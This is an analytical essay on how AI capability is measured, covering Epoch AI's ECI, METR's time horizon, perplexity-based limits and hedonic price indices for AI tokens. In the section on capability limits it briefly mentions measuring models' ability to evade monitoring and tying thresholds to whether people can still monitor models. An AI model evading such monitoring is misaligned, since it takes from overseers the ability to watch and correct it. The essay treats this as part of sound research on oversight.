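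The original method gave one best estimate for each AI model. Epoch has since replaced it with a Bayesian model, which estimates how plausible each combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes is, given the scores. An AI model's ECI is the average of its plausible capabilities, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

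Perfect scores are a problem for the method because no finite capability has an expected score of exactly 100%. Epoch therefore counts 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model expected to score 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99% is 22 points above. A model's other results limit the effect of this choice, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) finds that the cut-off still affects the index. Epoch also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose scores are all at the extremes.

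The table gives some of the scores that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026, shortly before the change of method.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
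| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The two reference models have no uncertainty intervals because their scores are set by convention. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its score relative to those two, and the intervals generally widen with distance from them. The intervals are calculated assuming that the S-curve is the right curve, so they don't include uncertainty about that choice.

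OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 if only software engineering is counted. Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. In the September analysis, that trend reached about 168 in early November.

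### Tests as products, models as periods

Stitching benchmarks together is much like continuing a price index, with benchmarks as the products and AI models as the periods. A linking benchmark has scores for both older and newer models, so it connects them as a product sold in two periods connects those periods' prices. A chain of such links allows comparison of two models that share no test, just as it allows comparison of prices in 1990 and 2020 without a common basket.

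The likeness goes as far as the algebra. If every slope were 1, the formula would become

ln(score / (1 − score)) = capability − difficulty + error.

This has the same form as the time-product-dummy regression for prices, with capability in place of the number for the period and negative difficulty in place of the number for the product. Both methods handle gaps in the data easily.

Both also revise their past figures. Epoch AI fitted an early version of the ECI to 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and it gave some models noticeably different scores from those in the September 2026 data.

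| Model | Early version | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own results haven't changed. Kimi K2's score rose by nearly six points, a larger shift that equals about five months of progress at the recent pace, though new test results and the rule of taking each model's best score may explain some of it. Consumer price statisticians have to leave published figures alone, but Epoch can revise its scores using all its data every time, which seems the better choice for a research tool. But if a forecaster compares a score from last year's index with one from this year's, the two may be on different scales.

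The comparison with price indices is weaker for the choice of tests. A statistical office adds a product to the basket because households have started buying it. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The last condition is necessary, but it gives AI companies some influence over which tests are included. Researchers write tests that current models can partly do, and what those models can do depends on what the companies have chosen to work on. If the companies neglect a skill and all models still perform very poorly at it, tests of that skill will have little effect on the index, however much users would value it.

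For 14 of the 59 benchmarks, nearly all of them older, the scores come from reports by the developers, who also sell the models. Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results, and reduces the problem by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. These steps help most with recent models, while the lower part of the scale still relies heavily on what companies chose to report.

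The most important difference is how the size of each link is determined. If a loaf cost $2 last year and costs $3 now, its price has risen by half. Economists argue about how to combine such changes, but they can observe each one without a theory. The claim that model C is 1.79 units better than model B depends on a theory, because someone has to assume a curve relating scores to capability to get that figure from C's 60% and B's 20%.

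The choice of curve can affect whether progress appears to slow down. The founding paper also tried a straight line that runs from 0% to 100% and is flat beyond those points. It fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. In the worked example with equal slopes, the S-curve makes the step from A to B 2.20 units and the step from B to C 1.79, so progress slows down. With straight lines, both steps are 40 percentage points, so progress is steady. Such differences partly average out over dozens of overlapping tests, and almost any sensible curve would show the broad upward trend, but it is much less clear that a change in the trend would also appear whichever curve was used.

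### Did progress speed up in 2024?

According to the founding paper, growth at the frontier nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports the change in ECI points, as a rise from about 8 a year to about 15. The September 2026 analysis instead separates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, from other models. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The best other models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

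Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, at about the same time as the speed-up, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step problems. Their estimated slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. Critics of the index argue that the change in tests could have produced some or all of the speed-up.

A steeper test doesn't distort measured progress if the fit estimates its slope correctly. Suppose capability grows by 0.5 units a year, measured first by tests with a slope of 1 and then by tests with a slope of 2. The models' results, converted with ln(score / (1 − score)), improve by 0.5 a year on the old tests and by 1.0 on the new ones. Dividing by the correct slopes gives 0.5 both times. But the fit penalises extreme values, which tends to pull uncertain slopes towards the average. If it estimates the slopes as 1.25 and 1.75, measured progress rises from 0.40 to 0.57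 units a year, a false speed-up of 43%. When this penalty is removed from the original method, the newer tests come out steeper still, at about twice the slope of the older ones.

The new tests may also measure something different. If they mostly require long chains of reasoning, reasoning models will do especially well on them, and the index will show a jump in general capability that comes partly from a change in what it counts as general. Adjusting the slopes cannot correct this. A price index has the same problem when its basket changes to follow what sellers offer, and here the tests changed just as AI developers had a new product, reasoning models.

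Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same speed-up in other data. It compared the ECI with METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from maths questions, and another built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well they predicted later results. The ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up, but the WeirdML index showed no speed-up. On those three, the best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise rate.

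Three of the four measures show progress speeding up, but they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be because they overlap. The ECI now includes METR's time horizon, WeirdML and most of the maths tests, and the maths index stitches easier and harder questions together with the same S-curve as the ECI. Epoch also cautions that the measures that sped up concentrate on programming and maths. Companies have worked hard on both because a computer can check the answers automatically, and progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

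WeirdML is the most interesting case because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and doesn't depend on joining old tests to new ones. Its steady trend is what one would expect if stitching had created the speed-up elsewhere. But WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

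The timing doesn't entirely fit the idea that reasoning models caused the speed-up, because the break in April 2024 came five months before the first of them. In Epoch's September data, the best non-reasoning score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months to May 2024, then by almost 9 in the next nine months. Perhaps companies had already found better ways to train ordinary models, or perhaps the newer tests exaggerated everyone's progress. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by several points either way, enough to make the early trend look much flatter or steeper than it was.

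Some speed-up in maths and coding seems likely. METR grades the difficulty of its tasks by how long people take to do them, rather than inferring it from the models' scores, and progress still speeds up in its data. But an earlier Epoch analysis put the acceleration in METR's data at 40%, against 90% for the ECI, so I would not put much weight on the exact ratio of 14 points to 6.

A more direct test would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024, but recent models have saturated most of those.

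## Can the gap between two model generations be measured?

Statisticians fix one number of a price index by convention, usually by setting the base year to 100. Changing that number doesn't affect growth rates, so ratios between index values are meaningful. Epoch AI has to fix two numbers, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because its method finds no point of zero capability. GPT-5's score is 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI but about 1.46 times on the founding paper's scale, and neither ratio is meaningful because both depend on how the scale was set. Differences are more promising because their relative sizes don't depend on that choice. If the gap between two models is twice as large as the gap between another two on one of these scales, it is also twice as large on the other.

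### Five points or seven hours

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. In Epoch AI's September data, the two are 5.0 points apart, about a fifth of the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The same step looks enormous on METR's time horizon, which Lewis points out rose from 293 minutes to 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the original 293, so measured in minutes, those ten weeks would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

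Most of the conflict disappears if we count doublings instead of minutes.

| Scale | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150.0 | 155.0 | 5.0 |
| Time horizon, minutes | 293 | 719 | 426 |
| Time horizon, doublings from one minute | 8.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |

Counted this way, the last step is about a sixth of the distance from one minute to Opus 4.5. Epoch AI noted that 5 points on the index roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index. By that rule, the ECI gap corresponds to one doubling, and METR measured 1.3. These figures are close, given that the 90% intervals of the two ECI scores allow a gap of about 2 to 7.5 points if their errors are independent.

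The two organisations largely agree about the models. The open question is whether capability is better measured in minutes or in the logarithm of minutes. More testing won't answer it, because both scales rank the models in the same order and predict the same successes and failures.

Lewis argues from common sense that task length in minutes doesn't measure capability, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then be about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The size of a step also depends heavily on the required success rate. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is about 40% as large as all earlier progress for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, and 145% as large for tasks it completes half the time.

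He also argues that the numbers are huge because the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. METR's own engineers did tasks taken from METR's code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to provide human times, but few of us would call the engineers ten times as capable. If human working times do grow exponentially with difficulty, taking their logarithms removes the exponential, and AI progress looks much steadier.

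This is plausible, but it doesn't make minutes the wrong unit. Someone who wants to know how long a job they can hand over needs the answer in hours, and employers pay for work by the hour. Lewis himself acknowledges that our intuitions might be logarithmic, like our sense of loudness, while the real growth is exponential.

### Where the intervals come from

The ECI doesn't avoid this choice. Its points get their size from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, and we can rewrite that curve for a very different scale. Define a new score

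x = 2^((ECI − 150) / 5),

which doubles with every 5 ECI points and gives GPT-5 a score of 1. If d is a benchmark's difficulty on the new scale and n is a number for its steepness, the ECI formula becomes

expected score = xⁿ / (xⁿ + dⁿ).

The two scales give very different distances between models, but every model's expected result on every benchmark is exactly the same on both, so we can't use benchmark scores to determine which scale is right.

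| Step | ECI | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The Claude step is a fifth the size of the GPT step on the ECI but slightly larger than the GPT step on the new scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had already fitted a curve of the same form as the new formula in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon. In their curve, x is the model's time horizon and d is the time a person needs for the task.

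Lewis concludes that benchmark data can do little more than rank models. The ECI's spacing between models depends on the assumption that the curve relating score to capability differs between benchmarks only in position and slope, which Lewis doubts. It implies, for example, that on any test with a given slope, going from 22% to 37% takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Without that assumption, any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in the same order fits the data equally well.

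Epoch AI considers the ECI linear. In theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. Epoch AI has also described a year of progress at the frontier as equal to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Both claims follow from the assumed curve, not from separately measuring how impressive the models are.

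A point would have a more direct meaning if every benchmark had the same slope, because it would multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every test. With the actual slopes, a 5-point gain multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Epoch could select benchmarks with similar slopes, but Lewis objects that the unit would then measure success at answering the questions, and the relation between that success and skill at maths or coding could still have any shape.

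We can compare some gaps between models however we stretch the scale, as long as the scores stay in the same order. The gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between the two GPT models. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have almost the same score, so the gap from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 starts about where the GPT gap ends, and we can't tell which is larger without trusting the scale's spacing. Claims that progress at the frontier has sped up also depend on that spacing.

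Lewis's argument is right about what the data can prove, but it leaves room for judgement. Making a gap of 5 points equal to one of 24 requires stretching the scale a lot, while hiding the difference between 6 points a year and 14 requires much less. People can also roughly order some distances without a scale. Lewis gives the example that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do.

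### The same problem in schools

Education researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether the gap between two groups of children grows as they get older. Suppose a typical child in one group scores 20 at the start of school and 60 a few years later, while a typical child in the other scores 30 and then 72. The gap has grown from 10 points to 12, but on a logarithmic scale, which ranks the four scores in the same order, it has shrunk from 0.41 to 0.18.

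Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, applied order-preserving changes of scale to reading scores from two large American surveys. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the Black-white gap in the early school years in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Bond and Lang concluded that scaling decisions probably produced all of the gap's growth up to first grade and some of its growth after that.

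School tests are a close parallel to the ECI because examiners also have to link easy tests, given to young children, to harder ones, given to older children. Lewis notes that some linking methods squeeze the upper end of the scale and others stretch it, with little evidence to choose between them. And examiners have better data than Epoch's 59 benchmarks provide, often hundreds of questions that thousands of children have answered.

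Bond and Lang's later solution was to rescale the scores according to how much schooling children with each score eventually completed, which tied the scores to an outcome outside the test. Researchers have tried something similar for AI.

### Measuring against people's time

METR's time horizon is the most developed attempt to measure this gap. Its unit, the time people take to complete a task, is easy to understand. It doesn't matter much whose time METR uses, as long as faster people are faster by the same factor on every task. If everyone had worked twice as fast, all the horizons would halve, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same.

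But METR also joins different sets of tasks. About the easiest quarter are very short software actions, while most of the rest are longer jobs that take many such actions in a row. A small improvement has a larger effect on the longer jobs. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of completing ten steps in a row from 35% to 60%. Lewis suspects that part of the speed-up in METR's data came from models moving from the short actions to the longer jobs. If so, METR's data provide weaker support for the speed-up in the ECI than they seem to.

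He also notes that if one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its time horizon falls by about 25%. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore perform better and get a lower score, which is awkward in a measure of the distance between models.

Human time is also becoming harder to use as a measure of the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. According to 53AI, METR later gave Claude Mythos Preview a figure of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take over 3,200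 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. When a model does better work than a person, the person's time no longer shows how hard the model's work was, and when nobody has completed a task, there is no human time to record.

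### People on the same scale

Another approach is to mark human skill levels on the AI scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the founding paper's data as if they were AI models. On technical and scientific tests, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54 and top performers 4.53, compared with 2.81 for GPT-5.

This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but the data are limited. Most groups had only two to four results, from studies with different time limits and incentives. The Lab also had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts, because most of the results for average people came from common-sense tests that are easy for people and have been hard for AI.

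Even with perfect data, human levels would mark positions on the scale but wouldn't show that the distances between them are right. Average people, generalists and experts are spaced almost exactly one unit apart, but that doesn't mean becoming an expert is as big a step as becoming a generalist. The Lab forecasts that AI will reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% range from May 2027 to March 2028. It extends a straight line far above GPT-5, the best model in its data, so the date depends on the spacing in a part of the scale where it had no models.

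### What people will pay

Lewis prefers economic measures to capability scores, and prices do let us compare the sizes of differences. If a firm would pay $200 a month for one upgrade and $100 for another, the first is worth twice as much to that firm. But the first upgrade didn't necessarily add twice as much capability. A small advantage can win most of the prizes, so the best footballers earn many times as much as an average professional without running many times as fast.

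Capability scores and economic results have also been only loosely related. During 2025, the best time horizons rose from about one hour to about five. METR's estimate of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. Lewis thinks AI has already changed programming a great deal, yet the time horizon stayed on its existing trend throughout. Money is a good unit for deciding whether an upgrade is worth buying, but it is less useful for finding out early how capable a new model is, because sales and productivity figures arrive later and depend on many other things.

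### A limit on perplexity

Some proposals for controlling AI need these distances. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Checking whether a model is above or below a single ceiling requires only an order, but deciding how far above people to set that ceiling, or how far apart to set the next ones, requires distances.

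Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next piece of a text. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next. A model that always assigned 50% to the right piece would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give 0. Loss is therefore a ratio scale for predicting text. It doesn't require weighting benchmarks, but someone still has to choose the text.

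Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), put log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Log-perplexity fell nearly twice as much from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the figures can't show whether the advance in capability was also twice as big.

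The spacing would matter a great deal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the companies had set limits 0.05 apart, getting from one to the next would have taken more than two years at the old pace but about four months at the new one. The ECI's trend for reasoning models shows no comparable break in early 2026. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so some of the change might come from training that concentrated on code.

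Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he also argues that companies can change the measured loss through how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit based on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

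The first drawback is the most damaging for a measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137. Stretching one of the scales can reconcile ECI points with minutes, because they rank models in much the same way, but it can't reconcile loss with the capability score here, because the two measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders.

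Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap would miss. He predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall. If the same held for the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. That pace is measured in ECI points, so the estimate also relies on the spacing that Lewis doubts.

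Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last has a fairly natural unit, the time the same research would have taken without AI, though this is hard to check. Altman and Brockman also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Companies could test that directly, without knowing how many points separate a model from a person. The test wouldn't settle how far beyond people AI should go, which the OpenAI post leaves to society.

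## What happens when a price index for AI relies on a capability score?

AI companies charge businesses by the token, a fragment of a word. A price index for tokens has the same problem as one for computer chips, because most improvement comes with new models while the old ones keep their prices. A hedonic index can handle this if there is a measure of how good each model is. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute uses a capability score that combines benchmarks. Any error in the distances between models on that score also affects the price index.

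### Better models at the same prices

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. The capability score comes from 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks and covers 782 models. As in the ECI, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, but Zhu estimates them in two stages. The first stage uses only ten linking benchmarks, each with at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after. The second stage keeps the linking benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and places everything else relative to them. This prevents a new benchmark with few results from distorting the link between old and new models, but any fault in the ten linking benchmarks affects the whole scale.

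The price index comes from the regression

ln(price) = a + β × capability + δ(month) + error,

where β shows how much more buyers pay for capability and δ tracks the price of a model of constant capability. Zhu runs it on 13 months at a time, keeps the change between the last two months, and chains these changes together. This allows β to vary, which matters because the premium for better models shrank. With the capability estimates taken at face value, one standard deviation of extra capability went with a price about 3.5 times as high in the first window and 1.9 times as high in the last.

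Between January 2025 and July 2026, matched-model indices fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). The main hedonic index fell by about 40% (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89).

Each monthly change in the index equals the change in the average log price of the models on sale, minus β times the change in their average capability. The price term raised the index by 0.07 a year, while the quality term lowered it by 0.58. So the average listed model became slightly more expensive, and the whole quality-adjusted fall came from models getting better.

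Half of the fall happened in two months, February and September 2025. The new entries included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in either month, so a matched-model index missed both falls. The hedonic index didn't fall from January to July 2026. The figure of 40% a year therefore mostly reflects a few launches and is a poor basis for a forecast.

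The paper's first version gave a faster fall, 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026. Prices for that month came from a different source, and the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Zhu concluded that the August drop reflected the change of source and removed the month, overriding a rule fixed in advance. That decision looks right, but the difference between the two estimates shows how sensitive the rate is to a single month.

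### The same ranking, a different price

The capability scores are estimates, so the rate at which prices appear to fall depends on how one handles the uncertainty in them. Zhu's main method draws 20 plausible scores for each model. The draws ignore prices, which blurs the relation between price and capability and makes the fall look slower. A second method pulls uncertain scores towards the average for models that entered in the same month, and a third treats every score as exact. Zhu doesn't know which method is correct for these data.

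The choice of linking benchmarks matters just as much, and some of them may be contaminated. The ideal check would compare models released before and after each benchmark, but seven of the ten linking benchmarks are older than nearly all the models, so Zhu compared models by year of release. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, behaved differently for models from different years. Contamination could explain this, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

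Removing these six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the price index much more. The table gives the annual fall, in logarithms, with 95% intervals.

| Treatment of uncertain scores | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Pulled towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
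| Treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The removal lowers the rate by 0.40 under the second treatment and by 0.51 under the third, but by only 0.17 under the first, where the interval for the change includes zero.

A price index can change a lot even when the ranking of the models doesn't. Suppose models A and B cost $1 and $2 last year, and this year C and D replace them at the same two prices. On one scale, the four models score 0, 1, 2 and 3. In each year, one extra point doubles the price, and the new models score two points higher on average, so a given level of capability now costs 75% less.

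On another scale, the models score 0, 1.9, 2 and 3.9. Their order is the same, and the new models are still two points better on average. But the price now doubles every 1.9 points, so two points are worth little more than one doubling, and the price falls by only 52%.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the index, because each point would be worth a tenth as much. The index depends on how the score gap between old and new models compares with the gap between cheap and expensive models sold at the same time, and a ranking doesn't show the size of either gap.

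Much the same thing happened in Zhu's data. With scores treated as exact, removing the six suspect benchmarks from the ten used for linking changed the average capability gain from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But the typical value of β fell from 1.00 to 0.48, so each unit of progress counted for about half as much in the index.

Common checks of a capability score can't detect this problem. Zhu's scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, but a rank correlation compares only the models' order. The audit also used the same S-shaped curve throughout, and a different curve could change the rate even if no benchmark were contaminated.

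The case against matched-model indices is stronger than the case for any particular hedonic rate. In all six versions in the table, the central estimate is at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate. But the central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, or from 29% to 59% a year. Two of the three intervals calculated without the suspect benchmarks also include zero.

### When cheaper tokens cost more

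Even a perfect price per token wouldn't show what a piece of work costs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more to run, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens. Token use can also vary nearly tenfold between runs of the same model on the same question.

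Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. But Artificial Analysis had measured those token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. About two-thirds of the observations use a token count from a later date. If a provider changed a model in 2025 so that it gave shorter answers, the data couldn't show the saving.

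The three resulting series cover different months. Two rise, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year, while the third falls by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. Zhu therefore withdrew the per-task result reported in the paper's first version. The price of a completed task may well have fallen a lot, but these data aren't enough to show that it did.

### Thirteen times cheaper, or 40%?

Other researchers work around the missing token counts by calculating what it cost to run a benchmark. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold, or 92%, a year. For example, a model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did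 so for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The average rate of decline across performance levels therefore depends on how many of them are recent.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They regressed the cost of completing a benchmark on the score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included all models, the cost fell almost half as fast. The rate also varied with performance, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest group of scores on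 GPQA Diamond to 31-fold for the highest.

The same researchers found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year. Both results can be true because someone who needs the same quality pays less each year, while someone who always buys the best model pays more. The best models cost more to run because they are larger and do more reasoning.

Epoch follows only the cheapest models, which explains part of the difference between its 92% and Zhu's 40%, but apparently not all of it. In Zhu's own data, the lowest token price among models above the January 2025 median for capability fell by 37% a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57% a year. Both declines are far slower than Epoch's. Epoch's inclusion of token use doesn't explain the difference either, since newer models have tended to use more tokens, which slows the fall in cost.

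The two studies also define equal quality differently. A cheap model that is unusually good at GPQA Diamond can set the price for that test in Epoch's data even if it does badly on other tests, whereas Zhu's scale also counts its other scores. The studies cover different periods, and neither shows what the average customer bought.

The headline figure of 40% counts every model equally, however much it is used. Weighting models by use might make the fall look much faster. For 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, a version of Zhu's hedonic index fell by 1.94 in logarithms, or 86%, when every listing counted equally. It fell by 3.07, or 95%, when Zhu weighted the models by tokens used. This is a small sample from a single year, but it shows that a price index for AI still needs weights after a capability score has adjusted for quality.

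*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) presents a price index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that covers text, speech and image models. According to Zhu, the aggregate index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. The OECD measures quality differently for each kind of model. For speech recognition, it subtracts the share of words the model gets wrong from 1. If errors fall from 10% to 5%, quality rises from 0.90 to 0.95, an improvement of less than 6%. Someone who corrects transcripts all day might say the model had become twice as good. The OECD's formula is reasonable, but the spacing of the quality scale is again a choice.

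### An AI economy worth $31 trillion

Estimates of real AI output depend heavily on the choice of price index. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates American spending on AI computing from data centres' electricity use, the chips they contain and the rental price of those chips. The estimated total rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Data on how companies divide their computing are scarce, so the paper assumes that half goes to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users.

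One way to estimate the real output of inference is to sort models into tiers by intelligence and track the cheapest token price in each tier. A chained Fisher index of these prices falls by 97% a year. Answers to benchmark questions also become about 2.2 times as long each year, and adjusting for this reduces the fall to 94%, or roughly a 16-fold drop in price each year.

Spending on inference rose 142% in 2025. The table shows how much real output would have grown that year if we divided the same spending by each price measure.

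| Source | What the measure holds constant | Annual fall in price | Growth in real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The individual model | 7% | 160% |
| Zhu, main hedonic index | A score from many benchmarks | 40% | 300% |
| André and colleagues | A quality index for each kind of model | 58% | 480% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The score on one benchmark | 80–90% | 1,100–2,300% |
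| Roodman and Bye | The score on each of five benchmarks | 92% | 3,000% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | The intelligence tier | 94% | 3,750% |

The comparison is rough because the measures cover different periods, and some track the price of tokens while others track the price of answers. Still, the same spending can represent growth of 160% or 3,750%, depending mostly on which price index is used.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", as if all AI activity took place on an island that imported electricity and labour from the human economy. They add the value of model training to revenue from AI services and subtract the imports. Nominal AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, about as much as the revenue of US passenger airlines. Real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in each of the two years to reach $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the GDP of the United States.

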